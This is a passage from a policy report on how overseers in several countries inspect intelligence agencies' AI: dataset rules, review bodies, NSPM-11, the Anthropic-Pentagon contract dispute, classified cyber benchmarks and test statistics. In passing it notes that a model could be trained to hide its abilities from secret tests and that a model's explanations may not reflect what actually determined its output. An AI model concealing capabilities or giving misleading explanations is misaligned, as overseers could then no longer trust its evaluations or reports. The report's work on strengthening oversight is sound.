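Parliament responded with the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, most of which took effect that October. Its new Part 7A sets lighter rules for datasets in which people have a low expectation of privacy, or none. An agency must consider:

- the nature of the data;
- whether the people concerned made the data public or agreed to publication;
- whether an editor or professional standards governed the publication;
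- how widely known the data are;
- how far others already use them in public.

No single factor decides the matter. Hacked medical records on an obscure website are public in a sense, but the patients didn't consent, no editor was involved and few people know the records are there.

Under Part 7A the head of the agency, rather than a minister, authorises the dataset, and a judge approves the decision. But if a judge has already approved a category, such as news articles, the agency can add datasets that belong to it without asking again. How many it can add this way depends on how tightly it defines the category. IPCO saw some draft applications shortly before the law took effect and raised concerns about how they defined their categories.

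MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of the datasets they held would qualify, and GCHQ estimated about 8%. These percentages may understate the change, since they count datasets rather than people, and a single copy of the public web could mention more people than all the other datasets combined.

The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International opposed any loosening of the old rules. Their case is strongest where the agency's purpose differs from the publisher's. Training a model on public podcasts only to turn speech into text does the speakers little harm, but training it to recognise their voices helps the agency find them in intercepted calls. In its draft code of practice, the government suggested that using data to build and test machine-learning models could be relevant to whether the expectation of privacy was low. IPCO agreed that the use mattered, but said that training a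 model did not necessarily support lighter rules and, depending on the model's purpose, "might actually suggest the contrary".

That seems the better reading. Training on public text is a good reason to spare an agency months of paperwork, but the resulting model can still be harmful. The approval covers the data, so overseers have to use an inspection to find out whether the finished model works or repeats personal details from its training data.

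Part 7B, also new to the act, covers datasets that an agency searches on somebody else's computers. The agency needs a warrant under the double lock, but auditing the searches may be impossible because agencies don't want to leave the data's owner a record of whom they are looking for. An agency's searches will therefore become harder to inspect as it buys more of its data as a service.

### Searching an agency's own systems

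The Netherlands divides control between two bodies. After a minister approves the use of an intrusive power, a three-member committee, the TIB, checks whether the approval is lawful. At least two members must have been judges, and the third is usually a technical expert. If the TIB objects, the approval lapses. A separate committee, the CTIVD, reviews how the agencies use their powers, and its staff can search the agencies' computer systems directly.

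In 2022, after a complaint from the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD ordered the two Dutch services to delete five bulk datasets. The law gave the services a year and a half to decide which data were relevant, but they had kept whole datasets for longer by declaring everything in them relevant. A reviewer who could only recommend changes might have waited years for the same result.

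A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 gave the CTIVD more authority over operations against countries with offensive hacking programmes. It moved some checks from before an operation to during it, and lets the CTIVD order a halt, subject to appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 over the plan, which Hubert thought weakened control. Although a reviewer who steps in later can't undo the original intrusion, no committee can foresee from an application everything an agency will find inside a foreign network. Continuous review also suits AI better, because an agency may retrain or replace a model many times while one permission is in force.

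Norway's parliamentary oversight committee can also search the services' systems, except for certain especially sensitive information. When Norway began collecting communications in bulk from cables that cross its borders, it gave the committee the power to ask a court in Oslo to stop unlawful collection and order the data deleted. The committee can't give those orders itself.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad. The foreign intelligence service now needs advance approval for much of its bulk surveillance from a new Independent Control Council, whose judicial members come from the federal courts. American judges have no comparable role when the NSA collects data entirely overseas.

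Canada's overseers have strong legal rights, but there has been a long dispute about using them. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve the main authorisations of the signals agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), before they take effect. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report* covers these and some authorisations for the security service, CSIS. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), founded in 2019, reviews the agencies' activities afterwards. By law, it can see everything the agencies hold except cabinet secrets, but it can't order an agency to change anything.

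CSIS let NSIRA's staff use its systems, but CSE preferred to have its own employees find documents and hand them over. NSIRA complained in several annual reports that it couldn't be sure it had seen everything. This matters for AI because if a reviewer asks for records on "translation models", a helpful employee may search for that phrase and miss a transcription tool that also translates. A reviewer using the system directly would notice the tool and ask about it. CSE can reply that its staff know the systems better and that an outsider with wide access is a security risk. Letting reviewers sit beside an employee who runs the searches would partly meet that objection, though they would still depend on the employee's access and patience.

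NSIRA will probably test the limits of its access again soon. In October 2025 it opened a review of AI in Canada's security bodies and reminded ministers of its right to "full and timely access" (*Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, 2025). The broadcaster CJME reported that the review would examine how the agencies define, use and oversee AI, and would point out "potential gaps or risks". In January 2026 NSIRA announced a separate inquiry into how CSE conducts its targeting (*Review of the Communications Security Establishment’s Targeting Activities*, 2026).

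The AI review has plenty to examine, since CSE has used its own machine-learning tool to translate more than 100 languages since 2022 and CSIS planned to trial AI for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). NSIRA is productive for a review body, with nine reviews, 67 findings and 45 recommendations in 2024. Canada's committee of parliamentarians, NSICOP, has other priorities. In 2025 it met ten times, continued a review of the prime minister's intelligence adviser and opened one on terrorist financing.

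### Inspectors-general in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand each rely on an inspector-general who works outside the agencies, unlike the American officials with the same title. Both inspectors-general can enter premises, search records and question staff under oath. They have some of the widest access anywhere but cannot order changes, so their influence depends on ministers and on publicity.

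Australia's inspector-general was early to look at AI. *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024) reports that a preliminary inquiry in May 2024 found the agencies were "cautiously integrating" AI, mainly to analyse large and messy datasets. By October 2025 the office was telling its foreign counterparts about an inquiry into agencies' AI use. It also oversees how the Australian Signals Directorate decides whether to keep a software flaw secret or disclose it, as IPCO does at GCHQ. If AI models find many more flaws, both overseers will have to judge decisions closely tied to an agency's computing power.

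Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's inspector-general, wrote that paper to prepare for a review of the country's two intelligence agencies. Neither agency had signed the government's charter on the fair and open use of algorithms, and Horsley intended to ask why. The New Zealand office described its work so far and its plans for more research at the 2025 meeting.

### When data and machines cross borders

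Each of these bodies can examine only its own country's agencies, though the agencies constantly work together. For example, if GCHQ intercepts a conversation between a lawyer and a client, it may need a judge's approval to keep it. If an American or Australian partner intercepts the same conversation and sends GCHQ a report, IPCO's commissioner has no legal power over whether GCHQ keeps it. GCHQ has voluntarily treated both cases alike but could stop doing so, and the commissioner has asked the government to make equal treatment a legal duty.

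The gap is wider for equipment. From 2013 to 2020 New Zealand's signals agency hosted an intelligence system belonging to a foreign partner. Horsley reported in 2024 that the agency hadn't told its minister, couldn't fully see what the partner was using the system for, and later forgot about it, so that its new leaders didn't know it was there. An inspector might have found the system by counting racks in the building, but would not have found it by reading the agency's list of its own programmes.

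AI models create a similar problem. Suppose a British agency trains a model on data that a judge has approved and gives it to a Canadian agency, which adapts it and uses it on its own intercepts. The British commissioner can check the original data, and NSIRA can check how the Canadians use the model. But if the model keeps misidentifying people, neither may be able to tell whether the training or the adaptation caused the fault, because the third-party rule may stop each agency from showing its overseer what the other supplied. If a partner holds a bulk dataset that a British agency couldn't keep without a warrant, British officers may be unable to ask the partner to search it, because that could circumvent the law, but no equally clear rule covers lending a trained model.

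When intelligence agencies rent computing power, it may be unclear who can inspect the machines. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Britain had hired Amazon Web Services to host data for its intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites this contract as part of the foundation for the agencies' AI. A British inspector can demand the agencies' logs, but may need records from an American company to check the number of chips. If several allies share capacity, the company may not be free to reveal what the others use. The allies could solve much of this by agreeing that each country's overseer may see total use, but not the other countries' jobs.

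Overseers have been trying to work together. The British commissioner's staff attend a European working group that held a technical meeting in Brussels in 2024. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have a council of their overseers, FIORC. Its *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* describes four days of talks in London that October, partly in classified settings. The heads of all three British agencies took part, and one day was about technology, including AI. IPCO and the Australian inspector-general presented a case in which both had an interest, and members discussed how to work together more closely when agencies share information overseas.

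They agreed to keep exchanging good practice on AI, but announced no joint inspection. The council is useful for comparing methods, and a small office like New Zealand's could use the British panel's questions instead of writing its own. But to close the gap, governments would have to let two overseers discuss the same secret operation. The German court suggested a way to do that in 2020. It held that the third-party rule must not obstruct oversight, and that the foreign intelligence service should make agreements with its partners under which overseers don't count as third parties. Five Eyes governments could write the same condition into agreements on shared models and data centres.

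### China and Russia

As far as outsiders know, no independent body reviews the Chinese or Russian services. China's civilian service, the Ministry of State Security, is formally part of the government, but the Communist Party controls it through bodies such as the Central National Security Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Military signals intelligence answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires the services to supervise their own staff strictly and lets citizens report abuses, but it does not create an outside inspector.

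Party supervision can be severe. Ma Jian, a former vice-minister of state security, received a life sentence in 2018 for bribery and other crimes. But the party's investigators look for corruption and disloyalty, and nothing suggests that they protect people from unlawful surveillance or publish what they learn about the ministry's computers.

Russia's main services answer to the president. The law on the Federal Security Service (FSB) mentions control by parliament and the courts, and lets prosecutors check whether the service obeys the law. But prosecutors may not examine the FSB's organisation, tactics, methods or means, which presumably include its computers. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law gave the services direct access to phone networks without effective safeguards against abuse. Russia has not been bound by the European Convention on Human Rights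 since 2022, so the court can't review later conduct.

The difference matters for any reciprocal agreement on intelligence compute. Suppose the United States and China agreed that each side's own overseers would certify how many AI chips its agencies had. If an American inspector general signed a false figure, a congressional committee, an employee or a newspaper might expose it. The Chinese figure would come from officials who answer to the same leadership that made the declaration, so Washington would have little reason to believe it. Beijing might also doubt the American figure, since cleared Americans would have produced it, but it would have several chances to learn if the figure was wrong.

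Party control might make an agreement easier for China to carry out, because leaders who wanted to keep it could enforce it without persuading a legislature or fighting a court case. They would still have trouble convincing foreigners that they were keeping it. If other governments insisted that China set up a body like IPCO, it would add little reassurance, because the party would appoint its judges. An agreement would have to rely on things that each side, or inspectors both sides trust, could check directly, such as the machines and power supply at a declared site.

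## Setting rules for classified AI and testing the systems

An overseer with access to an agency's computers also needs to know what the agency is allowed to do with its AI and how often the AI goes wrong. General AI laws mostly exclude intelligence agencies, so the rules for classified AI come from presidents, the agencies themselves and sometimes the companies that supply the models. They also control most of the testing.

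### Where general AI law stops

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. Makers and users of other risky systems must test them, keep logs and have people supervise them. None of these rules apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers any kind of organisation, including a company that runs such a system for an intelligence service. Governments had reason to want this wording because the EU's Court of Justice had held in 2020 that European privacy law still applied when a government made telephone companies hand over data for national security.

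The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the police use an intelligence service's face-recognition system to look for ordinary criminals, the act applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe also has to document it, even if a spy agency is one of its customers, and generally has heavier duties if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An agency that trained an equally large model purely for its own secret work would have none of these duties, so European regulators could know nothing about that model, even if they knew a good deal about the models the agency bought.

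The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. Critics can cite this condition against a government, but it doesn't require any agency to test a model or list its systems.

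These exemptions, like the one from the American lists of AI uses, are broader than secrecy requires. The AI Act already registers police and border systems in a section of its database that only regulators can read. An intelligence service could similarly test its models, log their errors and show the results only to people with clearances.

### From prohibited uses to the chain of command

American guidance on AI for civilian agencies also leaves out national security systems. President Biden set separate rules for them in October 2024 with a memorandum, NSM-25, and an accompanying framework. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, describes the framework as prohibiting some uses, requiring extra scrutiny for high-impact ones, and setting minimum practices for managing risk.

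Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They could not circulate an intelligence report based only on AI output without warning the reader, or remove people from decisions that lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Before starting a high-impact use, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, an agency had to assess the risks in writing, test the system in realistic conditions and have people who hadn't built it review the results. It also had to list its high-impact uses every year.

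An inspector general could have made extensive use of that framework, for instance by picking a system from the list and asking for its risk assessment. But agencies could waive the precautions, no outside body enforced them, and a later president could cancel everything unilaterally, as President Trump did on 5 June 2026.

The replacement is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which has four "pillars". *Adoption* means getting the most advanced commercial models to national security staff "without delay". *Adaptation* means fitting commercial or open-source models to secret work, and using customised models or ones built in-house where commercial products aren't suitable. *Assurance* requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Accountability* rules out using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful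 surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying that rule.

The memorandum defines its four technical terms but gives no figures for them. Controllability, for example, means that operators can monitor and correct a system. An overseer would still have to decide how quickly operators must be able to do this, and what error rate makes a system unreliable.

Responsibility for mistakes runs up the chain of command to the head of the agency and the president. If a model confuses two people with the same name and an analyst acts on the mistake, the analyst's superiors answer for it. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised this as making commanders "personally accountable", though the memorandum doesn't include the word "personally" or set any penalty. It also gives nobody outside the chain of command a part in the process. When an agency head makes an exception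 to the rules on contractors, for instance, the report goes to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The intelligence committees could ask for a copy, but nobody has to send them one.

Under the same memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable precaution for a system used during a war, but it also removes the strongest way a supplier could stop an agency from misusing a model.

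The president left most of the detail to later documents:

| Document | Who prepares it | Due in 2026 | Must it be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of Defense | 3 September | Not stated; the current directive is public |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September | Not stated |
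| Classified annex | Not stated | 3 September | No |
| Compute roadmap, covering secure data centres and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget office, with defence, energy and intelligence officials | 3 September | Not stated |
| Strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Defense and NSA director | 3 October | After White House review |
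| Standard test methods | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | "Where appropriate" |

By early December, three months after both were due, there was no public notice of the governance policy or the revised weapons directive. Officials may finish the annex and the roadmap without announcing it, so outsiders can't infer much from silence about those two. The governance policy matters most to an overseer, because the president cancelled NSM-25's "associated guidance" along with the memorandum. Unless officials have issued the new policy in secret, the agencies now work under NSPM-11's general terms and any requirements Congress has put into law, such as section 6602's duty to track how well their AI performs.

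### Two readings of NSPM-11

EPIC calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service" because it gives agencies almost no instructions on how to protect them. EPIC also objects to a phrase about the privacy and civil liberties "of American citizens". The Constitution and American surveillance law also protect many non-citizens living in the United States. A president can't remove those protections by memorandum, and elsewhere the text requires agencies to obey the Constitution and the law. Still, an engineer who took the phrase literally might build a filter that removes citizens' messages but leaves in those of permanent residents.

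Other critics worry about speed. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the order to revise the weapons directive within 90 days. He asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz say the memorandum is better than its critics suggest. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz oversaw policy on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon. Nguyen sees the memorandum as an attempt by the government to manage its dependence on technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". In his view, the agencies get commercial models quickly and build their own means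 of testing them, so that speed and safeguards support each other. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change", since experts in both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to answer for military AI. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire more technical staff.

Horowitz cautions that holding commanders accountable works only if the people doing so respect institutional checks, and doubts that many people trust this White House to respect them. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and money for independent evaluation. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The intelligence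 bills for 2027 would add reporting duties.

The loss of the list of prohibited uses matters to overseers. Suppose an inspector finds a tool that guesses people's religion from their faces. Under the old framework, the inspector could cite a rule against it. Now the inspector has to show that the tool breaks some other law, and the agency's lawyers will dispute that. The rules for high-impact uses may be easier to restore. NSPM-11 calls for a governance policy as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the guidance for civilian agencies, which already requires impact assessments, testing before use and continued monitoring for high-impact AI. If the new policy copies those requirements, Horowitz will have been largely right about continuity.

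### When a supplier sets the limits

A contract can restrict an agency where the law doesn't. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed over its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the armed forces and by contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

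The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of the laws, from 2018, gives a company 60 days to challenge its exclusion directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which Anthropic did on 9 March. The other case was decided first. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under the other law was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

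A month later the appeals court reached the opposite result and upheld the other designation, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for the president. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by the law. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was weighing its options. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A supplier that wants to limit how an agency uses its model may now lose far more than one contract.

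NSPM-11 adds to that pressure by requiring agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), written for its clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. Most readers took the termination clause as a response to Anthropic. Its wording could also cover a company that kept helping an agency with unlawful surveillance, because the memorandum's policies ban that too.

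The NSA is part of the Pentagon but negotiated its own contract with Anthropic. The contract reportedly bars using the model with Americans' data. In one respect, this is stricter than the limit the Pentagon had refused, because it would cover a single American's email as well as mass surveillance.

It would also be hard to apply. Americans' messages turn up in the NSA's intercepts whenever a foreign target writes to an American, and an analyst often can't tell a sender's nationality. The NSA would need a filter to remove Americans' data before it reached the model, and the filter would make mistakes. An inspector general could count those mistakes, but Anthropic couldn't, because the agencies run their classified AI on isolated networks. Inspectors should therefore ask for the contract and check the logs against both it and the law.

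Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, argued in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that technology companies can act as a check on secret government conduct when the public can't. They understand the technology, some of their staff have clearances, and the government needs their cooperation. An AI company is also likely to know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. If its engineers think a model is too unreliable to choose targets without a person, an agency should want to hear that technical warning.

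But the company is unelected and has a commercial interest in the outcome. It may negotiate its terms in secret, and the agency can buy from a competitor that asks for fewer limits. A company could also set its limits badly and deprive an agency of a tool it needs for lawful work. Nguyen separates two questions in the dispute: who controls a system once it is in use, and what the government may lawfully do with it. The no-disable clause gives the government control, which seems right for anything that soldiers' lives depend on. Nguyen would leave the second question to Congress.

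That arrangement is better in principle, and it would make the supplier's limits less important. Until Congress acts, though, a contract may be the only restriction on some legal uses that most people would object to. The supplier is most useful in a smaller role, warning the agency and its overseers about how the model fails. To do that, it needs a way to report to the inspector general without fear of losing the contract.

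### Testing models before they are released

Three days before NSPM-11, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It addresses one danger of companies' new models, their ability to help with cyberattacks. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. These tasks would measure hacking ability, and a model that scored above a secret threshold would count as a "covered frontier model".

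A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. All this is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

The order gives the NSA director the final say after consultation with other officials, but its wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. One sentence covers both the threshold and the sharing of results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next assigns "such a determination" to the director. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes this to mean deciding whether a model crosses the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026), takes it to include deciding when to share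 the results. If both are right, the same official decides which models cross the threshold and when developers and researchers can see the results.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because someone who knew them could work out which attacks the government can recognise, or train a model to hide its ability. Hickok accepts this but argues that the secrecy goes too far. The order doesn't provide for an unclassified summary for Congress or a role for GAO, and even the people who built a model may not learn its result if they lack clearances. Agencies could release yearly totals, such as how many models they tested and how many crossed the threshold, without revealing the questions.

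The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies practical gaps. Developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. A government store of details about the most capable models would also attract spies. Other developers will know that the government has separately made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, so the scheme may be less voluntary than it appears.

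The United States already had a civilian testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI has tested American companies' models under voluntary agreements and published assessments of Chinese ones, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026. Budd cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. A Republican who supports the administration's cybersecurity efforts, he asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

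Published evaluations matter to intelligence overseers because the agencies increasingly buy the same models as everyone else. A committee's staff could read CAISI's report on a model, without any clearance, and then ask the NSA whether it had found the same weaknesses. If the only evaluation is secret, they have to ask the agency for it. But publication was never complete. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency or cover all the leading companies.

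NSM-25, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, had also told the NSA's AI Security Center to develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities, in coordination with CAISI's predecessor. The 2026 change therefore shifted the balance towards an agency that already had a role in testing. The civilian centre used to be the developers' main point of contact, but now the NSA director sets the threshold and NIST is among the bodies consulted.

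None of these results would show whether an agency's own systems work. A model might find software flaws very well and still mistranslate a phone call in a regional dialect, particularly after an agency has adapted it. NSPM-11 addresses this by ordering standard methods of "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Testing means running the system and recording what happens, and evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough. Verification checks that the engineers built what the specification describes. Validation checks that the finished system does the job people need, since a system can meet its specification and still fail at that job. The methods must also cover upkeep, so that a system still meets the standard after updates.

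### One agency as user, tester and guard

The NSA now has several jobs with competing aims. It uses AI to analyse intercepts. It wants models that find software flaws it can use to break into foreign computers. Its AI Security Center is supposed to help companies protect their models from theft. Its director sets the threshold for covered models and helps write the test methods for the agencies, including the NSA.

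The director is also National Manager for national security systems, a role described in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, the National Manager can issue emergency directives across the government and regularly assess other agencies' security. The memorandum also sets deadlines for managing an inventory of national security systems, which could help an overseer look for undeclared AI.

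Combining these jobs has advantages. People who attack computers for a living are probably the best judges of whether a model would help an attacker, and few civilian testers know which flaws foreign services are already using. The NSA also has the classified networks that realistic tests require. If a separate agency had to recruit the same experts and build the same facilities, the tests would start later and might be worse.

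The conflict appears when a test result affects the NSA's other work. Suppose the agency tests a new model before release and the model finds a flaw in widely used software. The NSA would face the same choice as in the VPN case, between protecting American users and reading foreign messages. The agency might also want to delay a model's release while using the model itself. And when it tests its own translation system, a bad result embarrasses the people who bought the system, who may work in the same building as the testers.

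In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. It included a method supplied by the NSA. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in that method could have kept a secret way to predict its output. After leaked documents in 2013 pointed to deliberate NSA influence on encryption standards, NIST advised people to stop using the method. Outsiders could spot the problem because the standard was public, but they could not inspect a classified AI benchmark for similar flaws.

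Separating the teams inside the NSA would help a little, but both would still report to the same director. A better safeguard would be a second set of cleared testers elsewhere, perhaps at CAISI or one of the Energy Department's laboratories, who could repeat a sample of the NSA's tests and report any differences in the results to the intelligence committees. This need not cost much compared with the billions the NSA is reportedly already spending on testing.

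### The double black box

Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) names the wider problem in its title. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Many AI models are black boxes because their answers come from billions of parameters that no one can read as reasons. National security agencies are black boxes too, since the public sees little of what they decide or why. When an agency uses one of these models, the usual remedies for each kind of opacity stop working.

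Outsiders may find out that a bank's opaque lending model is unfair without understanding how it works. Rejected customers know they were turned down and can complain, and a regulator or journalist can compare the people the bank accepts with those it rejects. But someone whom an intelligence agency's model wrongly marks as suspicious usually never learns of it, and outsiders don't have the data to make a similar comparison.

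The remedies for ordinary government secrecy fail in a different way when officers rely on AI. A cleared inspector or judge can ask an officer why they put someone under surveillance, but if the officer acted mainly on a model's score, they may have no reason to give beyond the score. The model may produce a plausible explanation on request, but that explanation may not describe what determined the score.

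Deeks worries that Congress and the courts will be unable to tell whether such decisions are lawful, competent and open to correction. This problem is more serious in some cases than in others. With a good test and access to the results, overseers can find out that a model misses a third of the names in a recording without understanding its parameters. But they do need reasons when the law requires them, as when a judge must decide whether there is enough evidence to watch a particular person. An agency can avoid much of the problem there by using the model only to find documents and making an officer justify the decision from those documents.

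### What would make a test convincing

An agency that reports "the model is 99.9% accurate" has told its overseer very little. To judge the claim, the overseer would need:

- the test set, meaning the examples used, with an account of where they came from, who decided the right answers and whether the model had seen them in training;
- the failure rates, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately, for each language and type of source;
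- the conditions of use, including the version of the model, its settings, the data it receives and what a person checks before anyone acts;
- an independent rerun, in which the overseer's own staff repeat the test on the system in actual use.

The agency that runs a billion messages a day through its model might use it to pick out those that concern an attack. Perhaps one message in a million does, which makes 1,000 a day. If the model catches 99% of them, it finds 990. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages, it produces about a million false alarms. Although the model is right 99.9% of the time, only about one flagged message in a thousand concerns an attack. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take more than 1,000 analysts a full working day.

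Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave 10,000 false alarms a day, with about one flag in eleven genuine. Analysts could cope with that. But proving such a low rate takes a large test. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen examples, an overseer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about

3 ÷ *n*

so the agency would have to show 300,000 harmless messages without one false alarm. This is the same arithmetic as sampling racks for undeclared machines. An agency that tested 2,000 messages and found no errors could claim only that the rate was below about one in 700, which is compatible with well over a million false alarms a day.

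Small groups cause a similar problem. An agency may have plenty of labelled examples in Russian but only 200 in a rarer language. If the model misses ten of those 200, the measured failure rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be between about 2.4% and 9%. The rarer language may be the one that matters in the next crisis, and an average over all languages would hide this uncertainty.

An agency's test figures are only meaningful if the test resembles the conditions in which the agency uses the system. A model tested on clean recordings will do worse on a bad telephone line. An analyst who has to clear 500 flags in a morning will not check them as carefully as one who clears 20 for an experiment. Because agencies often replace or adapt their models, an overseer should also ask when the agency last changed the system and whether it repeated the test afterwards.

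The rerun guards against honest mistakes as well as flattering reports. The overseer's staff can do it on the agency's own computers. They should withhold some examples from the agency beforehand, so that it can't tune the model to them, and add new ones from recent work. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the staff should run each example several times. Small differences between the agency's score and theirs are normal. But if the agency reports 95% on 1,000 examples and the rerun gives 92% on another 1,000 of the same kind, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The staff should then find out whether the agency tested a different version, chose easier examples or labelled them more generously.

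The AI test range in NSPM-11's compute roadmap would be a convenient place for this work if the overseers' engineers are allowed to use it. The memorandum describes the range as serving "national security use cases" and doesn't mention overseers. A committee could make the engineers' access a condition of funding the range.

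## How faults in secret computer systems have come to light

Overseers have good reason to rerun an agency's tests, because agencies have sometimes been wrong about their own systems for years. The best-documented cases come from the United States and Britain, and most involve databases, search tools or budgets. No case of an AI model failing inside an intelligence agency has yet been well documented publicly, but the recent cases involve automated tools that raise similar problems.

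| Case | How it came to light | How long it had run | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA telephone records, 2009 | Lawyers' questions, then a report to the court | 2 years 8 months | Court restricted searches for months |
| FBI search filter, 2024 | Justice Department oversight | Not public | FBI switched it off |
| MI5 data storage, 2019 | Late self-report | Over 4 years | Inspections and a critical tribunal ruling |
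| CIA search of Senate drives, 2014 | CIA told the committee | Several days | Apology, no charges |
| National Reconnaissance Office funds, 1995 | Senate questions, then audits | About 4 years | Budget cuts and two dismissals |
| Trailblazer, 2002 | Whistleblowers, then an audit | About 2 years | NSA dropped the programme; prosecutors charged a witness |
| NSA bulk collection, 2013 | Leak | 7 years under court orders | Congress ended bulk collection of telephone records |

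### Questions about the telephone records

From May 2006 the surveillance court let the NSA collect records of a vast number of Americans' telephone calls. The records gave the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Analysts were allowed to search them only with a number that specific facts linked to terrorism. The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts, and its software compared the list with the incoming records every day. In January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the legal standard.

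The fault came to light after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing with the NSA. They emailed the agency the same day to check their understanding of how the list worked, as the U.S. government (2009) later told the court. Since August 2006, the NSA had told the judges that all the foreign numbers on the list met the standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted that description had asked colleagues to make sure it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it.

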